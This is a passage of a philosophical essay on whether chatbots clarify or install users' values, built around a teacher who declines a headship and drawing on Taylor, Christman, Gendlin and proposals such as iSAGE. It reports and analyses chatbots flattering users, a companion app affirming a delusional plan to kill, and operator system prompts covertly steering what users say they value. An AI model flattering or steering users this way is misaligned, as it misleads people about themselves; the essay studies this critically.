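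A draft such as "You care about being present with your pupils" goes further, because it turns remarks about one boy and one job into a general standard. The chatbot also proposes how widely that standard applies, though the teacher can edit the sentence. "With your pupils" covers a whole class but leaves out her mother, whereas "with people who depend on you" would include both and might oblige her to take time off work.

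Finally, the system can infer a value from messages she wrote for other purposes. Osler notes that many popular chatbots have memory features that draw on earlier conversations. Before the teacher has given any reason, such a chatbot might tell her that she has twice turned down work that would have taken her out of the classroom, and that she evidently puts her pupils before her career. She did turn down the work, but the chatbot picked those two refusals out of hundreds of messages, grouped them and named what they had in common, and she may not remember enough to object. A large contribution from the chatbot doesn't necessarily distort her values, though, because an inference from a year of conduct may be more faithful to her than a draft based on one evening's mood.

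The order is only approximate, because a leading question can influence the result more than a draft that the teacher completely rewrites. One way to estimate a contribution is to imagine replacing it with another. If the teacher would have ended up with a different value had the chatbot said "Tell me about your mother" instead, then its choice of topic did much to shape her value, even though few of its words remain in the result.

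### The case that this is ordinary

People do all of these things for one another. In *The Ethics of Authenticity*, Taylor argues that people acquire the languages they need to define themselves only through exchange with others who matter to them, whom the social psychologist George Herbert Mead called "significant others". Taylor counts art, gesture and love as languages, as well as words. In *The Politics of Recognition*, he adds that a person's identity depends partly on whether other people recognise it.

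This continues well after childhood. Taylor writes, in a passage quoted on the website Contemporary Thinkers, that people define themselves in dialogue with what the people who matter to them want to see in them, and sometimes in struggle against it. Even after parents have disappeared from someone's life, the conversation with them goes on within that person.

The teacher probably got the word "present" from somebody, perhaps the older colleague who trained her. If he had told her that she cares about being present with her pupils, few people would think anything was wrong, and many would say he knew her well. If a value stopped being someone's own once another person supplied the words for it, hardly anybody would have values of their own.

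If anything is wrong with a chatbot's contribution, it cannot be that the chatbot supplies the words. Anyone who objects to the chatbot but not to the retired colleague has to point to a difference between them. Taylor's account suggests one, because the significant others he describes matter to the person and want something from her. The teacher's father may have wanted an ambitious daughter, and her refusal of the headship may be partly a reply to him. A chatbot has no such hopes for her, although the company that runs it may hope that she keeps using it.

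### Whether a chatbot takes part

In *On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models*, Monti (2026) argues that chatbots affect how people understand themselves without being partners in the conversation. He starts from Jürgen Habermas's theory of communication. According to Habermas, people who talk to understand each other claim that what they say is true, that it is right by norms they share, and that they mean it. These claims rest on the speaker's relations to the natural world, to a community and to his own inner life.

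When the retired colleague makes his remark over lunch, the teacher can challenge it on each ground by saying that he has forgotten how bored she was last year, that he has no business judging her, or that he is flattering her. A chatbot can produce the same remark and defend it fluently, but Monti holds that it has no experience of the world, no place in a community and no inner states to support its claims. He calls such systems "linguistic machines", which converse well but lack the competence and agency of a participant. Any revision of values that comes from an exchange with one is therefore one-sided.

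Monti then turns to the language of Taylor's strong evaluation, which a community maintains and changes by using it. He argues that if chatbots fill public conversation with particular terms, they could narrow the language in which people understand themselves. He connects this with "value capture", the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's term for what happens when someone whose values are rich, subtle or still forming encounters an explicit, usually simplified statement of a value, and that statement comes to dominate her reasoning. For example, a walker might start out wanting to feel well and end up wanting to reach her daily step count. Monti thinks that chatbots can capture values without simplifying them much, because they adapt their language to each person. The teacher could replace her unease with a sentence about presence that fits her, and then use that sentence to judge every later offer.

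Monti also sees a political risk. Research he cites found that the values language models express are erratic, vary with context and respond to instructions from developers and expert users. A company or government could therefore influence the words in which people deliberate without giving them a say. Monti considers this a form of domination, which the philosopher Philip Pettit defines as the capacity to interfere arbitrarily in another's choices.

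Monti's argument is philosophical, and he does not measure whether anyone's evaluative vocabulary has changed. Not everyone will accept his claim that chatbots have no inner states, but his point about one-sidedness does not depend entirely on it. The conversation may change the teacher's view of herself, but it leaves the model unchanged apart from any notes in its memory.

A contribution can be one-sided. In Taylor's example, a novelist who teaches a reader a new emotion may have died a century ago. But the reader has to work out for herself whether the novel applies to her. The chatbot's sentence is already about the teacher, so she doesn't have to do that work, and she loses a chance to notice that the words don't fit.

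Schiller, Signorelli and Stamatiou put the contrast differently in *The Intercepted Self* (2025). They observe that a human assistant has a position and a life of her own, whereas an AI assistant exists only in relation to its user's context and responds as if from within the user's perspective. Drawing on Jean-Paul Sartre, they add that being seen by another person, even when it brings shame, helps to make someone a self. Users often like chatbots because chatbots don't judge them. But if the teacher tells a colleague that she turned down the headship because of the stress, she will also see the reaction of someone who covered her lessons for a month last spring, which gives her an outside view that the chatbot doesn't.

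### Deferring to a chatbot about one's own story

People can defer to others about what their experiences were, as well as about how to word them. The philosopher Eleanor Byrne calls it "narrative deference" when someone gives another person more authority than herself over an experience central to her life story. In one of her cases, a young man whose father assaulted him in early childhood asks his mother what happened and how it affected his character. He can't remember the events, but her account makes sense to him and he adopts it. Byrne thinks this may both help and harm him, because his mother's own trauma may have influenced her account. She also argues that people can defer to someone they don't much trust, provided they trust themselves even less on the matter.

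Osler extends Byrne's idea to chatbots but recognises that the fit is imperfect, since a chatbot wasn't present at the events its user describes and can't supply a memory the user has lost. However, people tend to experience a chatbot both as something like another person and as an impartial machine with access to vast amounts of information. Osler thinks this combination may lead them to defer to the chatbot's interpretations, even though it has biases from its training data.

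The teacher clearly remembers declining the headship, but she might defer to the chatbot about what her refusal meant. That is harder to justify than the young man's deference to his mother, because his mother saw what happened, while the chatbot has only read what the teacher typed.

Osler's other worry is that users may have too much control over the story. Chatbots tend to flatter and agree, so a user can get almost any account of herself confirmed by choosing what to disclose and how to ask. Her extreme example is Jaswant Singh Chail, whom police arrested at Windsor in 2021 for planning to kill Queen Elizabeth II. He believed he was a trained assassin, and his "girlfriend" on the companion app Replika reassured him of his abilities. Doctors later diagnosed psychosis, so his case is weak evidence about ordinary users, but it shows that a chatbot can affirm even a delusion tied to a plan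 to kill.

Too much deference and too much control can occur in the same conversation. Suppose the teacher hints in each message that she would like her reason for refusing to have been noble. The chatbot turns this hint into a statement about her pupils, which she takes as an independent opinion. She then defers to what was largely her own suggestion, so the chatbot contributed less than she believes. When the chatbot paraphrases her or chooses the topic, she is more likely to underestimate its contribution.

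*Political sense-making in "individual" human-technology-world relations* (Longo and Kudina, 2026) offers some evidence that people do not simply defer to AI. It discusses people who asked ChatGPT to describe them. The blogger Adam Chandler asked for a description based on all his chats. ChatGPT described him as eloquent, reflective and intellectually curious, which he said "sounded like me without being about me". Amanda Smith, a journalist, asked it to tell her something she didn't know about herself and found that it could only connect things she had already told it. Another writer, Eric Hal Schwartz, wanted an image of his life and first had to explain that he was not a photographer. On a Reddit thread where users shared their descriptions, one person remarked that "empathetic, thoughtful, occasionally self-critical" described basically everyone on Reddit.

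The philosophers Longo and Kudina describe how users first feel seen, then go through friction and correction, and finally share the portrait and test it on others. Over time, users learn what to expect and how to prompt for it. Longo and Kudina reject the view that algorithms replace introspection, and conclude that the users' agency is "distributed, not eclipsed".

Their material consists mainly of blog posts, press articles and one online thread, and people who publish their reactions to a chatbot's portrait are probably more inclined than most to question it. None of these writers had to make a decision based on the portrait. Some descriptions are also easier to dispute than others. Schwartz could say at once that he was not a photographer, but Chandler would have had trouble showing that he was not reflective. Words for values, like "reflective", are vague enough to suit many people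 and pleasant enough that few will object, so users may correct the facts and leave the evaluations as they are.

### A model that knows one's past

A detailed record of a user's life might partly answer the objection that she shouldn't defer to a chatbot that wasn't there to witness it. Giubilini and colleagues propose a personalized language model called iSAGE, trained on material the user selects, such as written reflections, social media posts, questionnaire answers and conversations about moral dilemmas. The training material could also include behavioural data. iSAGE would use it to infer the user's values, track how they change and point out where her conduct departs from them.

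Giubilini and colleagues argue that people learn at least some of their values by inference from what they have done and felt, and that close friends sometimes notice patterns a person has missed. The proposal depends on this view of self-knowledge, because a record of people's behaviour would add little if they knew their values by introspection alone. A record could also correct biases in memory, such as the tendency to make past choices look better than they were. Giubilini and colleagues believe that people's selves are fairly stable over months but change over years, partly through the choices they make. An account of how someone has changed could therefore help with self-creation too, by letting her consider whether she wants to go on in the same direction.

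In their example, Alex cares deeply about family and loyalty. She calls her parents every week and visits every holiday until a new job brings long hours and frequent travel. With access to her calendar and email, iSAGE would detect the longer gaps between visits and suggest video calls before her next trips. It might also tell her that over the past year family and loyalty have become less dominant for her than career and success. Alex can then decide whether she wants to be this way.

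The system would show how confident it is and what it relied on, and Alex could reject its description. Giubilini and colleagues think that even rejecting it would add to her self-knowledge, because she would have to consider whether it fits. This is better than presenting only a finished sentence, as happened in the teacher's conversation.

Alex's calendar can show that she visits less often, which she can check, but it can't show that success has become more important to her than family. She may have taken the job to pay for her father's care, in which case the same entries would be evidence of loyalty. Edelman's example of Janet and her miserable job raises the same difficulty. When iSAGE infers from the longer gaps between visits that Alex's priorities have changed, it is interpreting her behavior just as an ordinary chatbot would, and the amount of data behind the interpretation may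 make her less willing to disagree.

Schiller and colleagues also worry that a system designed to predict someone from her past may hold her to it. In their view, an assistant that does better when its user is predictable could make it harder for her to realise that she wants something different. Giubilini and colleagues partly anticipate this by having iSAGE model how its user changes. But its sample advice describes what the kind of person who made her past choices would probably do now, which is a poor guide for someone who hopes to become a different kind of person.

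They acknowledge that the proposal is theoretical and that nobody has tested such models for personal moral guidance. They also say iSAGE might make people doubt their ability to describe themselves, or might override their authority over themselves and produce self-fulfilling prophecies.

*Rage against the authority machines*, a paper on the design of artificial moral advisors, nevertheless counts iSAGE and the Socratic assistant as the two most promising designs. It contrasts them with "authority machines", whose verdicts users would simply accept. According to the paper, such deference is a poor way to gain moral knowledge and fails to uphold a person's place in her moral community. Yet the two designs are at opposite ends of the scale of contribution, since iSAGE infers a person's values from records of her life and the Socratic assistant mostly asks questions. So how much a system contributes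 doesn't determine how far its user defers to it. Alex, for example, could examine even a large contribution line by line.

### Friend, therapist and chatbot

Schiller and colleagues cite a 2025 report that companionship and therapy had become the most common use of generative AI, so the obvious comparisons are with a friend and a therapist. The table describes typical friends, therapists and chatbots.

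| | Friend | Therapist | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared history | Years of events, some of which the friend witnessed | What the client has said and done in sessions | What the user has typed, where the system keeps it |
| Something at stake | The friendship, and often the decision itself | A fee, a reputation and usually concern for the client | Nothing obvious for the model, but revenue for the company |
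| Answerability | Has to face the person afterwards | Professional rules, supervision and complaints | The model bears no consequences, and the company is at some distance |
| Willingness to disagree | Varies, and may cost a quarrel | Part of the job, at a suitable moment | Possible on request, but the tendency is to agree |
| People addressed at once | One or a few | One client or a small group | Possibly millions |

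A difference matters for authorship if it changes what goes into a statement of someone's values or where that content comes from. It matters only for trust if it gives the person more or less reason to believe the statement without changing what it says or what each party contributed.

Shared history affects authorship. When the retired colleague says that the teacher cares about being present, he may be thinking of the afternoon she missed her train to sit with a crying child, and that afternoon becomes part of what the sentence means to both of them. A chatbot given only "I didn't want the stress" lacks that history, so anything it adds has to come from its instructions and from how people generally write about teachers. With a year of her messages, it could draw more on her life, but only on the parts she chose to write about.

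Willingness to disagree also affects authorship. Osler's sister would accept a story in which Osler is bossy but question one in which she is quiet. An objection like that can get a claim dropped from the final account or changed. A chatbot that agrees with everything mostly polishes the teacher's opening story, and its agreement gives her little reason to believe the story.

A speaker's stake in the outcome affects how much a listener can trust a remark. If the school would be short of a good classroom teacher without her, a colleague's remark about her gift for being present is a little suspect, but the words and her share in them are the same as if he had nothing to gain. She knows what he wants, so she can discount his remark accordingly. She knows much less about what the chatbot's operator wants and whether it influenced the sentence. If the operator's commercial interest did change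 the wording, for example through the system prompt, it also changed the content, and that change is part of the system's contribution.

The number of people a system talks to does not change its share of the authorship in any one conversation. If a chatbot gave ten thousand other teachers the same sentence, the teacher's sentence would be just as much hers as if only she had received it. That would be a reason to doubt that the chatbot had noticed anything particular about her, which bears on whether to trust the chatbot. But one system would also have helped ten thousand people put their values into words, and experiments would have to test whether people then come to express their values in similar ways.

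Answerability is the hardest to place, because "author" sometimes means the person who has to answer for a text. In that sense the chatbot is not an author, however much of the sentence it wrote. If an author is anyone who contributes content, the chatbot's lack of answerability doesn't change its share and affects only how far the teacher should rely on it. If she declines the next headship because she cares about being "present" with her pupils, and the governors ask her what she means, she will have to explain a word that the chatbot chose.

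## Clarifying a value and installing one

If the governors ask the teacher what she means by being "present", they may also ask whether she has always cared about it. If she already cared about it in some form, and the chatbot's sentence made the value more definite, then the chatbot clarified it. If nothing she had felt or done before the conversation supported the sentence, the chatbot installed the value. How much the chatbot contributed doesn't settle which of these happened.

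### Four things an offered wording can do

The teacher and the chatbot type the same words in each version of the case below, and only the teacher's life before the conversation differs.

In the first case, the teacher's value was already definite, and the chatbot only names it. For ten years she has kept her phone in a drawer during lessons, and she tells trainees never to mark books while a child is reading to them. She could already have said what to do in almost any classroom situation, and lacked only a phrase for what her habits had in common. If she forgot the phrase tomorrow, she would go on making the same choices.

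The chatbot may instead make a vague value definite. She had felt uneasy about leaving the classroom and often stayed behind with a struggling child, but she had never worked out what mattered to her about this. She couldn't have said whether a head who dropped in on the same child for five minutes a week would be doing the same thing. After reading the chatbot's sentence, she thinks he wouldn't be.

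A third possibility is that the chatbot adds a value. In this case, the teacher refused the headship only because it looked exhausting. She likes teaching well enough and often marks books while children read to her. After the conversation, she starts to see divided attention as a failing and puts the books away. Her other values stay the same.

Finally, the chatbot may replace one value with another. She refused because her mother is ill and the head works on Saturdays, but she typed "stress" because she dislikes discussing her mother. The sentence about her pupils is more flattering, and she comes to believe it. In the spring she agrees to run a Saturday club at school, and her mother spends those days alone. A replacement may also only reverse the order of her values, if she cared about both her mother and her pupils all along.

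Naming a value or making it definite clarifies it, while adding a value or replacing one installs it. One sentence can do both. For example, it might sharpen a teacher's concern for her pupils and also move her mother lower among her priorities. The transcript would read the same in all four cases, so nobody could tell from it which had happened.

### The sceptical argument

Someone who accepts Taylor's constitutive claim may doubt that a system which supplies the words can ever clarify a value. The argument runs as follows:

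1. How a person articulates a value partly makes that value what it is.
2. In this conversation, the system supplied the articulation.
3. So the system partly made the value.
4. So the system did not clarify a value that the person already had.

People who think that values are simply found will reject 1, and 2 is only partly true if the teacher edits the sentence. But the sceptic's argument fails even if we grant both, because getting from 3 to 4 requires the further assumption that nobody can help make a thing and also clarify what was already there.

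That assumption does not hold for many vague things. Suppose an old deed puts the boundary between two farms along a ridge thirty metres wide. A surveyor who marks a line on the ridge partly makes the boundary, because until then there was no fact about which farm owned an oak near the top. She also clarifies the boundary, because the deed already ruled out a line through the valley, and the farmers now know better where their land ends.

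A value the teacher has not yet put into words can similarly limit which wordings fit. "You care about running a well-ordered school" doesn't fit someone who refused the chance to run one. Nor does "You care about exam results" fit someone who spends her afternoons with a boy whose marks will probably never improve. Taylor denies that thinking makes it so, on the grounds that people can't make themselves fit just any description. The sceptic leaves out this limit.

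This limit applies even if she had no words for the value before. Scripter quotes the philosopher Annette Baier, who observes that conscience need not take the form of words and that people who are certain an action is wrong often struggle to say why. Baier suspects that the intellectuals who insist on tidying up such people's views may be the muddled ones. If Baier is right, somebody can be firm about particular cases without having a general statement to offer, and any proposed statement has to fit those firm reactions.

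A sceptic can object that feelings and conduct are open to more than one interpretation. The teacher may stay behind with a child because she cares, or because she dreads going home. Taylor concedes in the 1971 essay that we interpret a person's account of herself together with her behaviour, so the behaviour is not a neutral check on the account. Still, any interpretation has to explain why she stayed on those afternoons and with that child. More than one interpretation can do this, but far fewer than the sceptic's objection requires.

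The sceptic has a better reply, which concerns memory. Once the teacher has accepted the word "present", she may remember her old unease as having been about presence all along, so the word seems to fit only because it has changed her memory. The philosopher John Christman, in *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy*, cites psychological research that supports this worry. People tend to accept claims that agree with their picture of themselves, and they search their memories selectively when looking for signs of desirable traits. But if her memory misleads her, it follows only that she can't easily know whether the chatbot clarified her value, which is a weaker claim than 4. Evidence from before the conversation, such as a diary or a colleague's recollection, could help her find out.

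### When several wordings fit equally well

The reply to the sceptic allows that the system may partly make the value, and the extent to which it could do so varies. Suppose the headship was to start at Easter, and three sentences about what the teacher values fit everything she had felt and done before the conversation. She may care about being present with her pupils, about not leaving people halfway through something, or about doing work whose effects she can see. Each explains why she refused the job, why the thought of leaving made her uneasy, and why she stayed with the boy until he understood his fractions.

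If all of these fitting wordings lead to the same option in a later choice, her value had already determined that choice before the chatbot said anything. Otherwise, her value had left the choice open, and the wording she accepts will determine it.

| Later offer | Being present with pupils | Not leaving people halfway | Doing work with visible effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another headship that starts at Easter | Against | Against | Against |
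| A headship that starts in September, when her class moves on | Against | No objection | Against |
| A post from September training one new teacher at a time | Against | No objection | No objection |

She would refuse another headship at Easter whichever sentence the chatbot had suggested, but if someone offers her the training post, the chatbot's choice of words may decide her answer. The number of wordings that fit is therefore a poor measure of how much remained open. How much remained open depends on how many of the choices she is likely to face would have different answers under those wordings, and on how much those choices matter.

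Picking one wording from *W* is not installing, because her earlier life supports each of them. But it can still be steering, a systematic push on what people say they value. A chatbot that always preferred the wording about work to the wording about people would push thousands of users in one direction, even if each user's past supported the value it gave them. Checking each conversation separately for a bad fit would not reveal this.

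Even if nothing in the teacher's past favours one of the three sentences, it still matters who picks. Christman's distinction between epistemic and normative authority helps explain why, though he applies it to citizens who state their values in political debate. A person has epistemic authority over her values if she knows them best, and normative authority if she is the one entitled to speak for them, whether or not she knows them best. Where several wordings fit equally well, there is no further fact for the teacher to know, so epistemic authority gives her no special claim to choose. Her claim comes from normative authority, because she will have to live by the sentence. A chatbot that offers her only one sentence makes the choice for her without telling her there was a choice.

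Her choice among the three need not be arbitrary either. According to Meijer, Taylor had doubts about the word "evaluation" because it suggests that we create our own values and base them on a "radical choice", one made without reasons. Since he judges strong evaluations by independent standards, the teacher can ask which of the three concerns is most worth living by, as well as which fits her past. She may drop her wish to see the effects of her work because she decides it is a little vain.

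### Earlier feeling and conduct

The most direct way to tell clarifying from installing is to compare the wording with what the person felt and did before the conversation. The comparison should include episodes they didn't mention to the chatbot, because the chatbot wrote its sentence to fit the ones they did. It should also include occasions that could have shown the wording to be wrong. For example, "You care about being present" is more informative if it explains why this teacher gave up running the school play, which she had enjoyed, than if it fits every teacher who has ever been kind to a child.

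Feelings, like actions, are evidence of what a person values. If a teacher rushed off at half past three every day but felt bad about it each time, her feeling bad is some evidence that she holds the value, even though her conduct alone suggests the opposite. Both feelings and actions may be better evidence than the person's own account. Christman discusses Thomas Hardy's novel *Jude the Obscure*, whose hero loves his cousin Sue while still married to his estranged wife. Jude breaks into cold sweats at the thought of Sue leaving and is jealous when he sees her with another man, but he tells himself that he feels only a friend's concern for a relative. An interviewer who relied on his words might have written a values card about family loyalty, and Jude would probably have approved it.

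The criterion fails when somebody acts as if he held a value but has other reasons for what he does. A second teacher stays late with struggling pupils three times a week because his marriage is unhappy and the school is warm. A chatbot tells him, "You care about being present with your pupils," which fits his behaviour. If he accepts this, he has gained a new value, but the criterion would count it as one he already had. The criterion can also miss a value that somebody has little chance to act on. A nurse whose ward allows her four minutes a patient may care deeply about unhurried attention, yet almost nothing in her conduct would show it.

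### Rival wordings

We can also ask whether the person would have accepted a different sentence just as readily. If the teacher would also have typed "Yes, exactly" to "You care about protecting your health", her "Yes, exactly" to the sentence about her pupils is weak evidence that it describes her better. The alternative should be about as pleasant to hear and as well phrased as the original, but lead to different choices. "You care about avoiding responsibility" is a poor alternative because she would reject it whether or not it was accurate.

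The important question is whether the teacher would have accepted the rival explanation of her refusal *instead*. But accepting both explanations is not always a bad sign. She may be deeply committed to both her pupils and her health, and both may have led her to refuse the job. A test that counted her agreement with the second explanation as evidence against the first would mistake a well-supported value for one the chatbot had planted.

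The opposite mistake, taking a newly installed value for a settled one, is more worrying. Suppose a man attends a weekend seminar on "radical honesty" and talks to a chatbot on Monday. It tells him that he values radical honesty, and he rejects every alternative it offers, including tact, loyalty and ordinary truthfulness. He acquired the value at the seminar two days earlier, so his firmness is not evidence that it is settled. Rejecting alternatives shows that a person now distinguishes between the wordings, which he may have learned to do very recently. The same problem arises if the chatbot itself taught him the value, by discussing its first suggestion for an hour before asking about alternatives.

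### A gain in understanding

A third approach is to examine the step from the old wording to the new one. In *Explanation and Practical Reason* (1989), Taylor asks how people can reason about values when they don't share a standard. He argues that we can sometimes compare two positions by looking at how someone moved from one to the other, rather than by the usual method of testing both against a criterion and choosing the one that does better. If we know that she moved from position X to position Y by removing a contradiction, clearing up a confusion or noticing something relevant that she had ignored, we have grounds for trusting Y more than X before testing either.

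In his simplest example, someone walks into a classroom and seems to see a pink elephant. He shakes his head, rubs his eyes, looks again carefully, and sees a pink elephant with yellow polka dots. The second report is far less likely than the first, which was only "maybe a pink elephant, maybe not", but he trusts it because he knows that rubbing his eyes and paying attention is a way to correct mistakes.

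Taylor thinks people learn about their own feelings in a similar way. In his example, Joe is unsure whether he loves Anne because he also resents her and confusedly assumes that nobody can resent a person he loves. When he sees that the two feelings are compatible, he becomes sure that he loves her. He can trust his new view because he reached it by clearing up a confusion. A friend can help him do this by offering an interpretation, and Taylor considers such offers the most common form of practical reasoning in our lives. So Taylor doesn't think an outsider's words make a change suspect.

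To apply the criterion to the teacher, we need to identify what mistake the chatbot's sentence corrected. Suppose the chatbot had first asked whether she would have taken the headship if it had been no more tiring than her present job, and she had realized that she would still have said no. She would have learned that she was wrong to put all her reluctance down to hard work, which is a gain in Taylor's sense. In the original exchange, the chatbot asked no such question and only replaced a plain sentence with a finer one, so it isn't clear that she corrected any mistake.

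The criterion doesn't identify the best of the wordings that fit, because Taylor's claim is only comparative. If the move from X to Y is a gain, then Y is better than X, but some third position may be better than both. For example, "You care about being present" may be better than "I didn't want the stress" but no better than "You don't like leaving people halfway".

Taylor also borrows from the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre the idea that real gains in understanding run in one direction. We can tell a convincing story in which people move from Aristotle's theory of motion to Galileo's and understand more as a result, but not an equally convincing story of the reverse. This suggests that telling the story of a change backwards is a useful check. It is hard to describe Joe as learning something when he goes from knowing that he loves Anne to doubting it because he thinks love rules out resentment.

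Klingefjord and colleagues used Taylor's idea in designing their moral graph. They wanted votes on "gains in wisdom" rather than "shifts in focus", in which people decide that something quite different matters. That is close to the difference between clarifying a value and replacing it. But GPT-4's stories were meant to make every move from one value to another look like a gain, and a capable writer can make a replacement look like a correction. An ambitious teacher might read that someone like her "realised that ambition had only ever been a wish to be noticed", and wrongly conclude that she had been confused about her own ambition, even though it was real.

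One of Taylor's examples shows how this can happen without a language model. Pete screams at his parents, is arrogant with his younger siblings and is very unhappy. Later he decides that he had been assuming, without quite knowing it, that the eldest child is owed more than the others. He rejects that principle, and things improve at home. Taylor presents this as moral growth, but he mentions that Pete's parents first described his feelings this way, to a social worker, and that Pete adopted the description afterwards. His parents stood to gain a quieter house. Pete may have had a fair complaint, such as doing most of the chores, and learned to see it as a confusion.

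Taylor says that Pete held the mistaken belief before anyone pointed it out, and if he did, the example works. But accepting the diagnosis is the same event as making the transition, so Pete's agreement that he was confused can't be independent evidence that he was. Anyone applying the criterion to a chatbot conversation therefore has to look for signs of the error from before the chatbot named it.

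### Learning how the value came about

Christman's theory of autonomy, first set out in 1991, suggests a different question, which is how the person would react if she learned how she came to have the value. As quoted in Mele's *History and Personal Autonomy* (1993), the theory holds that someone is autonomous with respect to a desire if she did not resist its development while attending to that process, or would not have resisted had she attended to it. Her lack of resistance must not result from anything that inhibits self-reflection, and her reflection must be minimally rational and free of self-deception.

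In the later paper, Christman asks whether a person would disavow the trait itself, rather than the process that formed it. She is not autonomous with respect to a trait if learning some aspect of how it developed would lead her to disavow it. His example is a woman who discovers that she is devoted to revolutionary activities only because of a kidnapping and torture she had forgotten. If learning this would make her disavow the cause, her commitment to it was not autonomous. But someone else may think her parents were too strict and still be content with the character her upbringing gave her.

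Suppose the teacher learns that an education authority short of classroom teachers runs the chatbot, and that its system prompt instructs the model to remind staff how much their pupils need them. She is annoyed, and would have closed the window had she known. On the 1991 version, this is enough to count against the value. On the later version, the answer depends on what she thinks of the value now. She may reject it, or she may decide that the authority was right about her even though it had its own reasons.

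Christman allows the teacher to accept the value ironically rather than wholeheartedly, since people live with some inner conflict. Alienation counts against the value, and by that he means that she feels bad about it, that it moves her only weakly or against resistance, and that she wants to be rid of it. The test is whether she would feel alienated if she actually reflected on the value, since someone may be able to reflect but never do so on a trait she would reject. Her reflection must also be free of influences that guarantee a particular result, such as drugs, intimidation or an education that leaves people unable to raise questions. Reflecting with the same chatbot under the same system prompt seems to belong on that list too.

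This criterion gives the wrong result for Jude. If he thinks about how he came to love Sue, he will do so with the conscience that his Christian upbringing gave him, and he will probably be ashamed. He would then disown the feeling that Christman himself describes as Jude's most basic drive. The opposite problem arises with an easy-going user who is told that the chatbot picked his "value" at random from a list of ten, laughs, and says that he likes it anyway. He doesn't want to disavow the value, so it meets the criterion, although the chatbot plainly installed it.

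Christman asks whether a person can accept a value as her own, given how she came by it. The easy-going user shows that this is slightly different from asking whether the value was there before, since a person may be able to accept a value she acquired yesterday. Asking this can also unsettle a commitment. Christman imagines a woman who announces at breakfast that she has been reconsidering her commitment to her partner. Even if she has decided to stay, the announcement may shake them both. Likewise, a teacher who had cared about her pupils for years might trust the feeling a little less after a long explanation of where the words for it came from.

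### Later choices

We can also wait and see what the person does. If the teacher turns down the next two promotions, gives up some money as a result, and explains herself in the same terms to people who have never heard of the chatbot, then she seems to hold the value and not just to have agreed with the wording. This is worth checking because agreeing with a chatbot takes almost no effort. Meijer quotes the political theorist Mark Redhead's remark that we can't choose to be an atheist one day and a Catholic the next, since such commitments depend on a language and a tradition that take time to learn. On a smaller scale, a person who accepts a fine phrase without the habits and contrasts that go with it may similarly find that it doesn't affect what they do.

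But a person's later choices alone aren't enough to show whether a value was clarified or installed, since either can change what the person does. The teacher who never used to mind marking books during reading but now puts them away follows the wording as faithfully as the teacher who has kept her phone in a drawer for ten years.

The criterion can also rule out a value that a person held all along. Suppose the teacher has always cared about being present, but takes the next headship because the salary will pay for her mother's carer, and regrets it every morning. Her choice goes against the value as worded, but her regret suggests the wording was right. And if the chatbot remembers her "value" and reminds her of it whenever she mentions a job offer, she may stick to it only because of the reminders.

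We learn more from later choices when we compare them with earlier ones. If the chatbot only named her value, her choices should hardly change. If it made a vague value definite, they should change mainly in cases that used to leave her undecided, such as the job of training new teachers. If she starts to decide differently in cases she had never been unsure about, such as Saturdays with her mother, the wording has probably done more than clarify her value.

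### When a new value is a good one

The teacher who refused the headship only because it looked tiring tries giving each child her full attention after the conversation, at first because the chatbot's sentence made her curious. She notices that a quiet girl reads better when nobody is marking beside her. Lessons become more interesting. A year later she would not go back to her old way of teaching, and when she learns what the system prompt said, she shrugs. The chatbot installed this value, since nothing she felt or did before supported it, and it is hard to see what she has to complain about.

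She may even have made a gain in Taylor's sense, because she had overlooked the relevant fact that children can tell when an adult is only half listening. But that is a fact about the children rather than about her. An installed value can therefore correct a mistake about what is worth caring about and still be a wrong description of her past.

Philosophers disagree about how much the origin of a desire matters in such cases. *Autonomy and History* discusses Mikhail Valdman's theory that it doesn't matter at all. According to Valdman, a desire becomes someone's own when she deliberates and decides that it is worth keeping and acting on. The teacher could meet this condition after her year of trying. The paper objects that both Valdman's theory and theories that require proper origins demand too much, because many autonomous desires have neither a proper origin nor a deliberate decision behind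 them. For example, a woman may love the sea because her family lived beside it, without ever having considered whether to keep loving it.

Even if installing a value is not wrong in itself, other things about the conversation may be. Most obviously, the chatbot made a false statement about the teacher. In this version, "You care about being present with your pupils" was untrue when the chatbot said it. The chatbot could have introduced the same value honestly, for example by saying that some teachers try to give a child their whole attention and asking whether that appealed to her. She could then have considered the idea on its merits, without first having to decide whether it described her accurately.

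The philosopher Agnes Callard's book *Aspiration* (2018) helps explain why this matters. Callard describes people who work towards values they don't yet have, such as a student who takes a music class because she would like to love music she now finds dull. The student can't fully see what makes the music worth loving, but Callard argues that she can still act rationally, on provisional reasons she expects to replace with better ones as she learns. She acquires the value largely through her own effort, knowing that she doesn't have it yet. But a teacher who hears that she *already* cares about being present has less reason to practise. She may also stop looking for evidence that the value is worth having, because she thinks the only question was whether it was hers.

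Replacing a value is harder to excuse than adding one, because the person loses something and may no longer be able to judge the loss. The teacher who now runs the Saturday club may be sincerely glad that the conversation "helped her see what mattered". But she is judging the change by the value it gave her, and she would probably be just as satisfied if the chatbot had moved her the other way. To find out whether she is better off, somebody would have to consider the Saturdays her mother now spends alone, and her new ranking gives her little reason to do so.

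## Whether recognising oneself in the words is evidence

When the teacher types "Yes, exactly", she is saying that the chatbot's sentence expresses what she values. Values interviews depend on this kind of endorsement. A card is finished when the participant approves it, and in Klingefjord and colleagues' trial 89.1% of participants said they felt well represented. The best case for trusting such statements comes from psychotherapy.

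### Trying words against a feeling

The philosopher and psychotherapist Eugene Gendlin studied recordings of therapy sessions and came to think that the clients who made progress were the ones who slowed down, groped for words and took back what they had just said. He taught this way of talking as a skill in his 1978 book *Focusing*.

A person who is focusing attends to a "felt sense", Gendlin's term for a bodily and at first unclear feeling about a whole situation. She waits for a word or phrase to come and then checks it against the feeling. Most phrases leave the feeling as it was. When one fits, she notices a small release. Gendlin's example is a traveller who has a nagging feeling that she forgot something. She remembers that she never answered a party invitation, which is true, but the feeling continues. Then she thinks of the photographs she had meant to bring, and it stops.

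The person in this example can use the feeling to rule out a true statement as well as false ones. If the teacher had tried "stress", "boredom" and "Saturdays" against her unease about the headship, and only "present" had eased it, we could learn a good deal from her acceptance of that word. Gendlin thought the right words also change the feeling they express, so he could agree with Taylor that her unease is no longer quite the same. But the other three words would still have failed to ease it.

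All this depends on whether she would have refused a wrong wording. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that the chatbot's sentence fits her, and she says yes to every sentence that does fit. If she would also say yes to a share *q* of the sentences that don't, the chance that an accepted sentence fits is 1/(1 + *q*), whether or not she is sincere. If *q* is 10%, her yes raises the chance from 50% to 91%. If *q* is 60%, the chance rises only to 63%, and if she would accept any sentence, it stays at 50%.

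### Answers that researchers secretly reversed

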